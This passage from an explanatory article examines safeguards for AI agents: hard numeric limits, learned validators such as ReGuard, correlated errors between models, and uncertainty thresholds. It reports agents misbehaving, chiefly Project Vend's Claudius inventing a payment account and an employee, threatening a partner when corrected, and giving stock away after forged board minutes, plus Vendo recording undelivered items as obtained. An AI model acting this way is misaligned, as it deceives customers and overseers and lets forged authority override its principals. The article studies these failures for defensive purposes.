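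Each run covered 52 simulated weeks. Demand depended on price, advertising, season and trust, which tended to fall after large price rises. The shop paid $3,000 a week in overheads. The instructions were to balance profit and trust, to seek higher sales volume, or to seek higher margins.

| Instructions | Model alone: profit (violation rate) | With Guardian: profit | Full Chimera: profit |
|---|---|---|---|
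| Balanced | $1.34 million (8.7%) | $1.69 million | $1.89 million |
| Volume | −$99,000 (82.7%) | $658,000 | $1.52 million |
| Margin | $1.62 million (11.5%) | $1.69 million | $1.96 million |

The Guardian enforces its rule in code, so the violation rate was necessarily zero, whether or not the model proposed fewer bad prices.

The volume runs give the clearest evidence for hard limits. With the same instructions, adding the Guardian's limits turned the model's $99,000 loss into a $658,000 profit. But the model kept proposing deep discounts, and the Guardian kept raising them to barely profitable prices. When a model proposes prices below the minimum every week, the minimum in effect sets the price, and whoever chose the 15% minimum margin probably did not intend it as the shop's strategy.

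Chimera earned more than twice as much in the volume runs, but its causal engine may not explain the whole difference. The simpler agents received a goal such as maximising profit through volume, while Chimera's prompt kept the balanced goal and mentioned volume only as background. In the balanced runs, which are a fairer comparison, Chimera's advantage over the Guardian alone was about 12%. The causal engine had also learned from 25,000 simulated episodes, which a real shop with a new product would not have.

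One person designed the system, the simulator and the tests. Each result comes from a single run with one random seed, so nobody can tell how much of a 12% difference is due to chance. A model newer than GPT-4o might also make fewer bad proposals.

Some of the paper's figures also disagree:

- In the margin run without checks, trust falls by 48.6% in one place and by 32.8% in another.
- The larger fall leaves trust at 0.36, although the simulator's description gives 0.4 as the minimum.
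- Three designs, two strategies and 52 weeks make 312 simulated weeks, not the 156 that the paper reports.
- The Guardian design earns 43% to 87% of Chimera's profit in one passage, and earns less "by 43-87%" in another.
- The starting price is $10, which is far below the cost of $50. From there, the Guardian could reach its floor only by breaking its own limit on weekly changes.

This is a reason not to rely on the exact profits, but it doesn't undermine the claim that a price floor prevents sales below cost.

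### What the check of 174 million states proves

Akarlar also wrote a mathematical model of the Guardian in TLA+, a language for specifying how systems behave. A program called a model checker then explored what could happen over 52 weeks, with four possible price changes (−50%, 0%, +20% and +60%) and six levels of advertising spending each week. It examined 174,268,417 states, about 7.6 million of them distinct, and found no violation of the profit margin, the price cap or the two advertising limits.

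The paper presents this search as proof that Chimera cannot make certain mistakes whatever the language model proposes, but the checker never tried some rises the model could propose, such as 7% or 33%. For prices, the limits can be proved from the code without a search. The last two steps lower any price above the cap to the cap and raise any price below the floor to the floor, so every number that goes in comes out between them as long as the floor is not above the cap.

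That condition would fail if the supplier raised the cost to $140, because a 15% margin would then require a price of about $165. The code applies the floor last, so it would set the price at $165, above the $150 cap. Chimera's simulated cost stayed at $50, so this problem never arose. A safer program would stop and alert someone when its limits conflict.

The proof also concerns a model of the code, which may differ from the program that runs in the shop. The proof offers no protection if an action can reach the checkout system without passing through the Guardian. Akarlar writes that the language model must deliberately call its tools, but for a hard guarantee, the software must check every final action, whether or not the language model requests a check.

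### How wrong an allowed number can be

The guarantee from a numeric limit is easy to state in general. Let x be the output, v the true or best value, and L and U the limits. Since x lies between L and U,

|x − v| ≤ max(|v − L|, |U − v|).

However badly the model hallucinates, the error is at most the distance from the true value to the farther limit. With limits of $59 and $120 and a best price of $78, the distances are $19 and $42, so the output price can be wrong by at most $42. If the best price is unknown but lies within the limits, the error is at most the width of the range, $61.

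Compared with charging $78, charging $59 costs the shop $361 a week and charging $120 costs it $784. The limits therefore cap the weekly shortfall at $784. Without them, charging $8 would cost the shop $4,900 a week.

Clipping to fixed limits never increases the error if the true value is within them, because it moves an out-of-range number to the nearest limit, which is closer to the true value. Constrained decoding can increase the error. For example, if the true value is $78 and constrained decoding turns $48 into $150, the error grows from $30 to $72, while clipping $48 to a lower limit of $55 reduces the error to $23.

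A narrower range gives a stronger guarantee. If the price can move by only 10% from $80, it stays between $72 and $88, and the shortfall is at most $100 a week. But if a shortage raises the best price to $110, the $88 limit forces an error of at least $22, even when the model proposes $110. Narrow limits suit products with stable prices. They are hardest to justify for unfamiliar products, which is also where limits are most needed.

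The bound applies to each output separately. An agent that prices 1,000 similar products could be wrong by $42 on every one, and the losses recur each week until someone corrects the prices. A company may also want to limit totals, such as the number of price changes in a day. Non-numerical conditions, such as who may receive a refund, need a rule engine, and machines that keep moving after a command need limits that account for that motion.

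### Limits need facts that the model did not supply

Limits bound the error only if the model can't change them. Suppose the pricing tool takes both a price and a cost from the agent. If the agent invents a cost of $30, as in the earlier example, the 15% margin rule gives a floor of about $35, and the loss-making price of $45 passes. With an invented cost of $5, the floor would be under $6, and even $8 would satisfy the margin rule.

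Rate limits have the same weakness. If the agent reports that the last price was $400, a 50% limit on increases would allow $600. Only the fixed cap of $150 would still hold, because it does not depend on anything the agent wrote.

The software should therefore read the cost and the last price from its trusted state, here the shop's database. It also needs a reliable way to identify the product, because a price floor based on another lamp's cost would be useless.

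Facts from a database can also be out of date. If the supplier raises the cost from $50 to $65 and the shop updates its records once a month, the $59 floor will allow sales at a loss for weeks. The software can reduce this risk by recording when each figure was last confirmed and refusing automatic price changes when that date is too old.

Somebody also has to choose the limits. Akarlar estimates that a company typically needs 20 to 50 rules and already has them in its policies and procedures. Writing and checking the formal specification took about 40 hours. It seems plausible that existing policies include a margin requirement, but less so that they include the highest price customers will accept for something the company has never sold. In that case, a limit such as $150 is also a guess, though a person made it in advance and can be asked about it.

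Sensible limits can become wrong as costs and demand change. If the log of repairs shows that the software keeps lowering prices to $150, either the model has started to overprice or the market has moved past the cap. An employee has to compare the prices with current costs and sales to find out which. Akarlar also points out that a company might want to relax its 15% margin during a fight for market share, which Chimera's fixed rules do not allow.

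## Learned validators that predict outcomes

A learned validator is a trained model, or a prompted second model, that predicts whether a proposed output or action will turn out well. It can use patterns that nobody has written down as a rule. For example, a rule that allows any price from $59 to $150 accepts both $60 and $78, although $78 earns the shop $324 a week more. A learned validator could in principle predict that $78 would earn more. But some of its predictions will be wrong, so some bad proposals will pass.

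### What validators take in and return

| Validator | Takes in | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | A question and a complete answer | An estimate of how likely the answer is to be right |
| Process reward model | A question and the steps written so far | A score for each step |
| Prompted judge | Instructions and a proposal, both as text | A verdict such as yes or no, or a score |
| Consequence model | A situation and a proposed action | A prediction of what will happen if the agent takes the action |

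An outcome reward model learns from complete answers marked right or wrong, and a process reward model learns from marks on each step. Suppose an agent invents a supplier price of $30, adds a 50% markup and proposes $45. The outcome model scores only the $45 result, while the process model can give the invented price a low score. In 2021, OpenAI researchers used an early outcome model to pick the best of many sampled solutions to school maths problems. In 2023, they found that a process model picked correct solutions more often.

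A prompted judge needs no additional training. Developers describe the standard in a prompt, add the proposal and ask for a verdict. They can also turn a yes-or-no verdict into a finer score. The preprint of *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) does this by subtracting the judge's score for the token "NO" from its score for "YES".

A consequence model is trained on records of actions and their results, such as whether a car crashed or a product sold. These records can come from real use or from a simulator.

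Any of these validators can hallucinate too, as Kang's reward model did when it rated invented statements as true.

### How many mistakes get through

A validator's usefulness depends on how often the agent is wrong, as well as on how many errors the validator catches. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 prices for familiar products and another 1,000 for unfamiliar ones, and the validator wrongly rejects 5% of the good prices in both groups. The other figures are also illustrative:

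| | Familiar products | Unfamiliar products |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 100 | 400 |
| Share of wrong proposals caught | 90% | 60% |
| Wrong proposals accepted | 10 | 160 |
| Good proposals accepted | 855 | 570 |
| Wrong share of accepted proposals | 1.2% | 21.9% |

In general, if w is the share of proposals that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones caught and r the share of good ones rejected, then

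wrong share of accepted proposals = w(1 − c) ÷ [w(1 − c) + (1 − w)(1 − r)].

If the agent got worse but the validator still caught 90% of errors, 6.6% of accepted prices would be wrong. If only the validator got worse, the figure would be 4.5%. Unfamiliar products are likely to cause both problems, because the validator may lack the same facts as the agent. A catch rate measured on familiar products is therefore a poor predictor of the validator's performance on a new product range.

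The rejection rate is also a weak warning sign. In this example it only doubles, from 13.5% to 27%, while the number of wrong prices that reach customers rises from 10 to 160.

### How ReGuard predicts whether an agent can recover

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) presents a consequence model called ReGuard (Recovery Guardrail). It adapts an idea from control engineering, the safety filter, which allows a proposed action if safety can still be maintained afterwards and otherwise substitutes a fallback. ReGuard takes only text as input, such as a description of a car's position or the contents of a web page.

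Its designers first define a failure margin, ℓ(s), for each state s of the world. The margin is positive in safe states and negative in failed ones. For a car, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping agent with a spending limit, it is the budget minus the total in the cart.

The margin describes only the present. The safety value function, V, describes the best that the agent can still do:

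V(z) = max over all ways of acting [ min over all future times of ℓ(s) ]

Here z is the agent's internal representation of the situation, based on the text it has received. The formula finds the smallest margin from failure under each way of acting from now on, and returns the largest of these margins. Suppose a car would come no closer than 3 metres to an obstacle if it steered left, but would hit it if it steered right or went straight. The value is then 3. If every choice leads to a crash, the value is negative, even if the car is still some distance from the obstacle.

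Nobody can check every possible future, so ReGuard learns V from a Bellman equation, which links the value of one moment to the value of the next:

V(z) = max over actions a [ min( ℓ(next state), expected V(next situation) ) ]

Each possible action is thus scored by the smaller of two numbers, the margin after that action and the value of the situation that follows. The current value is the highest of these scores. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds rewards together, so later gains can make up for an earlier loss. Taking the minimum prevents this, so good driving cannot offset a crash.

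The expression in square brackets, Q(z, a), is the value of taking action a and then acting as safely as possible. Pandya and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 3.2 1B, to estimate Q by trial and error in a simulator. After each action, training moved the estimate closer to the value the equation gives for the resulting margin and situation. They gave that margin a little extra weight because training on the unmodified equation might never converge.

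These estimates provide both the monitor and the fallback. The monitor checks the sign of Q for the action that the agent proposes, and the fallback is the action with the highest Q. The switching rule is:

- If Q(z, proposed action) is above zero, run the proposed action.
- Otherwise, run the fallback action.

Training the monitor and the fallback together matters because whether an action is safe depends on what the fallback can do afterwards. A good fallback can recover a car from positions where a poor one would crash, so the two fallbacks need different monitors.

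### ReGuard in a driving simulator

The driving test used a car moving at constant speed past two obstacles. At each step, the model chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. Pandya and colleagues first had each guardrail drive the car itself instead of supervising an agent. For this test, they extended the equation so that ReGuard also learned to reach the end of the track.

| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
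|---|---|---|
| Guardrail with full access to the simulator's state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Small model trained on that guardrail's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Small model trained on a judge's verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The comparison with GPT-5 favors ReGuard, which had trained for 66 hours in the same simulator. GPT-5 had no practice on this course and little time to reason, and it is now an old model. Comparing ReGuard with the other small models is more informative because they started from the same Llama model. Training on actual outcomes gave 77.3%, compared with 44.4% for training on a judge's opinion of each action. Training on near-perfect advice did slightly better than training on outcomes, but such advice is rarely available outside toy problems.

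ReGuard was much better at approving safe actions than at catching unsafe ones. It approved 99% of the actions its fallback could have recovered from, but flagged only 56% of those its fallback could not have recovered from (the true-negative rate). It overestimated its ability to recover. In the earlier pricing example, a validator with these rates would reject only 1% of correct prices for familiar products, but 4.7% of the prices it accepted would be wrong.

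GPT-5 had the opposite problem. It flagged 92% of the actions after which its own driving would have failed, but approved only 2% of those after which it would have recovered. As a monitor, it would override an agent almost all the time. GPT-4o was scored as approving 0% of good actions and flagging 1% of bad ones, which would mean it was wrong about nearly every action. This looks more like a problem with the prompt or the scoring than a measure of its judgement.

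The obstacles stayed in the same positions throughout, so the test measures how well ReGuard learned one course and provides little evidence about how it would perform on unfamiliar ones. According to the preprint, ReGuard also has no formal guarantee of safety, though statistical methods could add one after training.

### Why looking one step ahead is too late

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to supervise three Llama models as they drove simulated cars. For comparison, they trained a monitor modelled on Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate crash. This monitor produced the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation stopped whenever the monitor detected danger. It did not increase how often the cars reached the goal, whereas ReGuard achieved the highest success rate with all three models.

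Giving the one-step monitor a fallback helped little, even when the fallback was the small model that had reached the goal 81.9% of the time by itself, because the monitor handed over control too late. In the driving prompts printed in the preprint, the car moves 5 metres per decision and has a turning radius of 12 metres. If a wall blocks the whole road ahead, the car gets 12 metres closer to the wall before it is moving parallel to it, even with the wheel fully turned.

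| Distance to the wall | Going straight for one more step | One-step monitor | Monitor that looks further ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | Leaves 15 m, enough to turn | Approves | Approves |
| 15 m | Leaves 10 m, too little to turn | Approves | Overrides, and the car turns in time |
| 10 m | Leaves 5 m, but a crash is already certain | Approves | Overrides, too late |
| 5 m | Hits the wall | Flags | Overrides, too late |

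Similarly, an agent running a shop may place a large stock order that passes a check of today's bank balance but leaves the shop unable to pay next month's rent.

Pandya and colleagues also tested ReGuard as an adviser to another language model that played a human driver. With advice from ReGuard whenever danger was near, the driver reached the goal 64.2% of the time, up from 44.9%. But ReGuard's prompt already contained the correct steering direction, so the experiment mainly tested whether ReGuard could persuade the driver.

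### Shopping on a $50 budget

In a simulated online shop, ReGuard had to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items before checkout. One cart held seven items worth $469.89. Llama 3.1 8B used some of its removals on cheap items, left a $101.99 item in the cart and checked out at $118.98. ReGuard and GPT-4o both got the total down to $40.94.

The test used only eight carts. ReGuard succeeded on seven, as did GPT-4o, which had no special training. The small model that ReGuard was built from succeeded on five, so 150 hours of training raised its successes by two. Pandya and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o did well because public web data contains many similar tasks.

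This task does not need a learned validator. A short program that removes the five most expensive items will always leave the lowest possible total, and a hard limit at checkout can block any order above $50. A learned validator is more useful when nobody can write the rule, as when comparing a price of $60 with one of $78. But the shop can train one on outcomes only if it has sales records or a simulator that reliably predicts customers' behaviour. Pandya and colleagues list the need for such simulators as a limitation. A product the shop has never sold has no sales records, and a simulator of its demand would be partly a guess.

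### An AI manager for an AI shopkeeper

Project Vend, Anthropic's experiment with a shop run by a Claude model, tested a prompted judge in a real business. In the first phase, the shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, worked alone. Anthropic reports that Claudius for a time told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. It also made up a conversation about restocking with "Sarah", supposedly an employee of Andon Labs, which ran the experiment with Anthropic. When a real employee pointed out that Sarah did not exist, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service.

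Many of Claudius's pricing mistakes did not involve a hallucination. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. It also offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. It announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days.

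In the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. Seymour set sales targets, banned profit margins below 50% and required Claudius to get approval for every financial decision. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved.

But Seymour was lenient. It denied over a hundred requests to give customers easier terms and approved about eight times as many, roughly 89% of the total. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop an item's full price instead of part of it. The business began to make money, but Anthropic suspects this may have been in spite of Seymour. Anthropic notes that Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots, as one would expect from two agents running on the same model.

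Anthropic found procedures more useful, above all the requirement to research a price and delivery time before quoting them. This seems plausible, because research brings in facts from outside the model, while Seymour mostly added a second opinion from the same model. However, Project Vend did not compare the same shop with and without Seymour, so Seymour's separate effect is unknown. Between the phases, Anthropic also switched to newer models, rewrote the instructions and added tools for tracking customers and stock costs. Employees had also begun to tire of asking for discounts.

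Journalists at the Wall Street Journal tested both versions in their newsroom in late 2025. According to the reporter Joanna Stern's account, carried by To Vima, the first version gave away nearly all of its stock, including a PlayStation 5. The second version, with Seymour in charge, held out for a while. Then a colleague showed Claudius forged board minutes suspending Seymour's approval powers and all profit-making sales. Claudius told Seymour, who accepted the news after some discussion, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals as its input filled with conversation. Seymour also apparently had no separate record of who sat on the board. Checking the minutes against such a record would have exposed the forgery, however persuasive it was.

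### AI-run shops in 2026

Agents have improved since then, though the evidence is mixed. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* concluded that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by June 2026, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson doubted that humans could run the vending machine in Anthropic's office much better, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

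The same article describes an agent called Vendo, which had to buy supplies for a conference while about 25 of Fortune's editors and reporters tried to trick it. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery. But when dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as obtained when they were not. A validator would have caught these errors by checking the suppliers' confirmations, but not by reading Vendo's notes alone.

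Luna, the agent that runs a shop in San Francisco, has done less well. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summed up a local news report with the words "losing money fast".

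Simulated results look better. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. On the September 2026 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. But none of these follow-ups compares the same business with and without a supervising agent, so they do not test what one adds.

### Generators and validators make the same mistakes

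Seymour's leniency is an example of a general problem. Language models tend to be wrong about the same things, so a validator may miss many mistakes that it would catch if its errors were independent of the generator's.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A model used as a judge overrated weaker models because it marked their errors as correct whenever it would have made the same ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models used as judges give higher scores to models that make similar mistakes,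 and that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is zero, only the first term remains. Suppose that each model accepts 10% of false claims, so the second model catches 90% of false claims in general. Its catch rate for the first model's errors can be much lower:

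| Correlation between errors | False claims that both accept | Share of the first model's errors that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 67% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 58% |

The two correlations come from experiments with 15 open models, in which simple classifiers used the models' internal activity to judge claims. The correlation averaged 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. In the pricing example for familiar products, if the catch rate fell from 90% to 58%, the share of accepted prices that are wrong would rise from 1.2% to 4.7%. The experiments used fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text that another wrote.

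Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry as much information:

effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation]

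For k = 9 judges, this gives 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of this kind cannot raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%.

When all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the answers counted as wrong are matters of opinion. Still, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

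Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 maths problems and found 17 (5.2%) that none of them solved. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. No method of choosing among the models' answers could therefore get more than 94.8% right. However, a validator that can reject every answer can abstain on the problems that no model solved.

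### Searching for a proposal that passes

A validator becomes less reliable if an agent can keep trying until something passes. Suppose the validator catches 90% of wrong prices, and an agent that does not know the cost invents a new price after each rejection. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one of five wrong prices passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Verdicts on similar prices will be correlated, so this figure is too high. But if the validator explains its rejections, the agent can use the explanations to find a price that passes.

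Picking the proposal with the highest score has a similar effect. A larger search finds more good proposals, but also more that the validator overrates. Suppose the validator overrates 1% of proposals so much that they score above every good one. A single proposal then has a 1% chance of being overrated. If the agent generates 100 proposals and submits the one with the highest score, it has a 63% chance of submitting an overrated one.

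Training a model against a validator is an even more thorough search, since each update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The preprint of *From Refusal to Recovery* notes that language models easily drift into gibberish when training optimises only a reward. Developers usually prevent this with a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities. Pandya and colleagues could not use such a penalty because it would have shifted the zero point that separates safe actions from unsafe ones. Instead, they restricted ReGuard to tokens that were likely under the original model. When ReGuard had to write whole sentences of advice, they also added the original model's scores to its own. In their case the gibberish would have come from the guardrail itself, but training an agent against a validator also rewards high-scoring outputs, even if they are worse in ways that the score doesn't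 measure.

Besides capping the number of attempts, a shop can check whether high scores still predict good results by comparing a sample of accepted prices with later sales.

### What a different model, a tool or a new fact adds

Using a validator from another company does little to reduce shared mistakes. In experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, two models of the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for models of different families. With another type of classifier, the rates were 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, largely because some models were much more accurate than others. A developer choosing a validator should therefore put accuracy first and a different model family second.

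Asking each model about a claim and its opposite can expose some shared errors even when nobody knows which claim is true. In a shop, the two claims might be "The supplier charges more than $40" and "The supplier charges $40 or less". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. Gorbett and colleagues give an example in which two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those also both accept the true one. The check detects those 6 shared errors but misses the other 4, because a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is consistent.

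A tool can add information that neither the agent nor the judge has. A judge that reads only the agent's reasoning may well approve the $45 price, which the agent based on an invented cost of $30, no matter which company built the judge. A judge that can look up the real cost has good reason to reject the price, even if it is the same model as the agent. Ordinary code is cheaper and more reliable than a judge for a comparison this simple.

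The $60 price is harder to catch, because no database contains the missing fact, which is how many people would buy the product at each price. The shop can find out by experiment. At $80 it would sell 26 units in a week, and at $85 it would sell 21. If demand follows a straight line, these two results show that weekly sales equal 106 minus the price, so the best price is $78. The week at $85 would earn $45 less than the week at $80. Real sales vary from week to week, so the shop would need a longer trial, but the trial would give a validator sales evidence, which a second opinion can't provide.

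## Uncertainty scores and thresholds for holding back an answer

An agent often has to answer before anyone can run a trial or look up the missing fact. The software around it can still compute an uncertainty score and hold back any answer whose score exceeds a threshold. The score should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong, but on unfamiliar inputs it may no longer separate right answers from wrong ones, and a threshold that worked before may let too many errors through.

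### How the scores work

The score that requires the least extra computation, almost none, is the probability the model assigned to its own answer. Software multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens, or averages their logarithms so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. Some commercial providers do not reveal these probabilities. Wording also distorts the score. If nearly all of a model's probability falls on answers that price a lamp at $50, it may still be split among "$50", "50 dollars" and "The cost is $50", so each version looks uncertain.

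Another option is to sample several answers and measure how many agree. The consistency check described earlier does this with only two answers, and the model abstains if they differ.

Semantic entropy measures how widely the sampled answers spread over different meanings. Software, usually with the help of a second model, groups answers that imply each other and calculates

H = −Σ p × ln(p),

where p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose an agent answers a question about a lamp's cost five times: "$50", "50 dollars", "The cost is $50", "$30" and "$45". Three answers mean the same thing, so the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2:

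H = −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.95

Five matching answers would give a score of 0, and five different ones would give ln 5, or about 1.61. If the shop holds back any answer that scores above 0.5, it holds back this one. The main drawback is the extra computation, because the model must generate a full answer for every sample.

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and is trained on answers labelled as right or wrong. Most probes use activations from the model that wrote the answer, which rules out closed commercial models. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) avoided this limit in *Grounding Probes* by giving the question, source passages and finished answer to a separate open model and probing that model. They trained the probe on about 15,000 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which people marked claims that the supplied passages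 did not support. Each check took 60 to 198 milliseconds, while semantic entropy takes seconds.

The software can also prompt the model to rate its confidence in its answer, or ask it whether the answer is true and use the probability of "True" as the score. Either method needs only one short extra call, but a model that has learned a falsehood may well give it a high score.

Researchers usually compare uncertainty scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On RAGTruth, Rathmayr and colleagues' probes reached 0.88 to 0.89 with four open models. When they asked the same models whether an answer contained anything unsupported, the AUROC was 0.42 to 0.73. They tried only one prompt, so better wording might narrow the gap.

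### Errors that a model repeats

If all five answers had been "$30", the semantic entropy would have been zero, even though the lamp costs $50. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors like this in four open models on science and trivia questions. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. The table shows the range of AUROC across the models and both sets of questions.

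| Score | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's own verdict on its answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe combined with a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was almost bound to do poorly on the repeated errors, because the researchers selected errors on which the sampled answers agreed. The probes' results are more informative because they show that activations contain some evidence of an error even when the answers never vary. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but repeated errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. As models get larger, sampling will therefore miss a growing share of their errors.

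The second model helps because many repeated errors are particular to one model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error. This is compatible with the earlier evidence that models share mistakes, because making the same error consistently is a stricter test than giving the same wrong answer once.

Reasoning before answering also makes errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. On 500 maths problems, two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. The model also made fewer errors with reasoning, so agreement between its answers was not necessarily less useful overall. But a high answer probability predicted a right answer with reasoning off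 and a wrong answer with reasoning on, so a developer who changes this setting has to retest the score.

### How scores hold up in a new domain

Probes often fail outside the domain they were trained on. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained probes for five open models in six domains, including general knowledge, law, finance and code. The average AUROC was 0.78 within a domain and 0.56 across domains. Some of these domains were classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of financial news, where an error has little in common with an invented fact.

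Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that detectors trained on RAGTruth had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.55 on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. The detectors may have learned to recognise the type of task. In RAGTruth, models hallucinate much more often when they turn structured data into text than when they answer questions or write summaries. A rule that flagged every data-to-text answer and nothing else reached 0.71 on RAGTruth, about the same as three published detectors (0.70 to 0.75).

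Scores transfer better between similar tasks. When Tan and colleagues trained probes on science questions and tested them on trivia, or the reverse, the AUROC for varying errors was still 0.86 to 0.92. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports 0.63 to 0.87 between three question-answering datasets. The probes from *Grounding Probes* reached 0.84 to 0.94 on questions from another benchmark, HaluEval, but only 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries. Even the good results on HaluEval may overstate how well the probes work, because *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reached 0.98 there just by comparing the wording of the false and correct answers.

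Hussain and Kantarcioglu also tested 22 detectors on RAGTruth, and none exceeded 0.57, even though the domain had not changed. They used only 500 examples, while *Grounding Probes* used 15,000, which may explain much of the difference. Changing the model seems to matter less than changing the domain. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that a probe trained on one model's text typically lost only 0.02 to 0.04 when tested on another's.

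A score that works well within each domain can work less well when domains are mixed, because a typical score in one domain may be unusually high in another. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026), the AUROC of two scores fell to 0.57 and 0.60 on a mix of several domains. Adjusting the scores to each domain restored much of the performance, but this requires examples from every domain.

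### Conformal calibration, step by step

Even a score that ranks answers well needs a threshold. Conformal calibration sets one from past cases. Suppose a shop uses a validator to score proposed prices, with higher scores for prices that look more likely to be correct. The shop has 199 past prices it knows were wrong, and it wants at most 5% of new wrong prices to pass.

1. Run the validator on all 199 wrong prices.
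2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate (199 + 1) × (1 − 0.05) = 190, rounding up if necessary.
4. Make the 190th smallest score the cut-off.
5. Accept a new price only if it scores above the cut-off.

This works because a new wrong price, if it comes from the same source as the 199 known ones, is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200 when added to them. It passes only if it ranks among the top 10, which has a 10/200, or 5%, chance of happening. Ties don't raise that chance as long as the shop rejects a price whose score exactly matches the cut-off. With fewer than 19 known errors, the calculated rank is higher than the number of scores, so the shop would have to reject everything.

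*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) uses the same method to catch citations that do not support the sentence they are attached to.

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 199 errors that the shop might have collected. For a particular set, the true rate could easily be 3% or 7%.

Even a useless validator that gave random scores would meet the guarantee, letting through 5% of wrong prices but only about 5% of right ones. The share of accepted prices that are wrong can also differ from 5%. If 40% of proposals are wrong and the validator accepts 95% of the right ones, 3.4% of accepted prices are wrong. If it accepts only 20% of the right ones, 14% of accepted prices are wrong.

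Other methods directly limit the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, test thresholds on labelled examples, from the strictest to the most lenient. A threshold passes if the upper limit of a confidence interval for the error rate among accepted answers is below the target. They stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

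### How unfamiliar inputs break the guarantee

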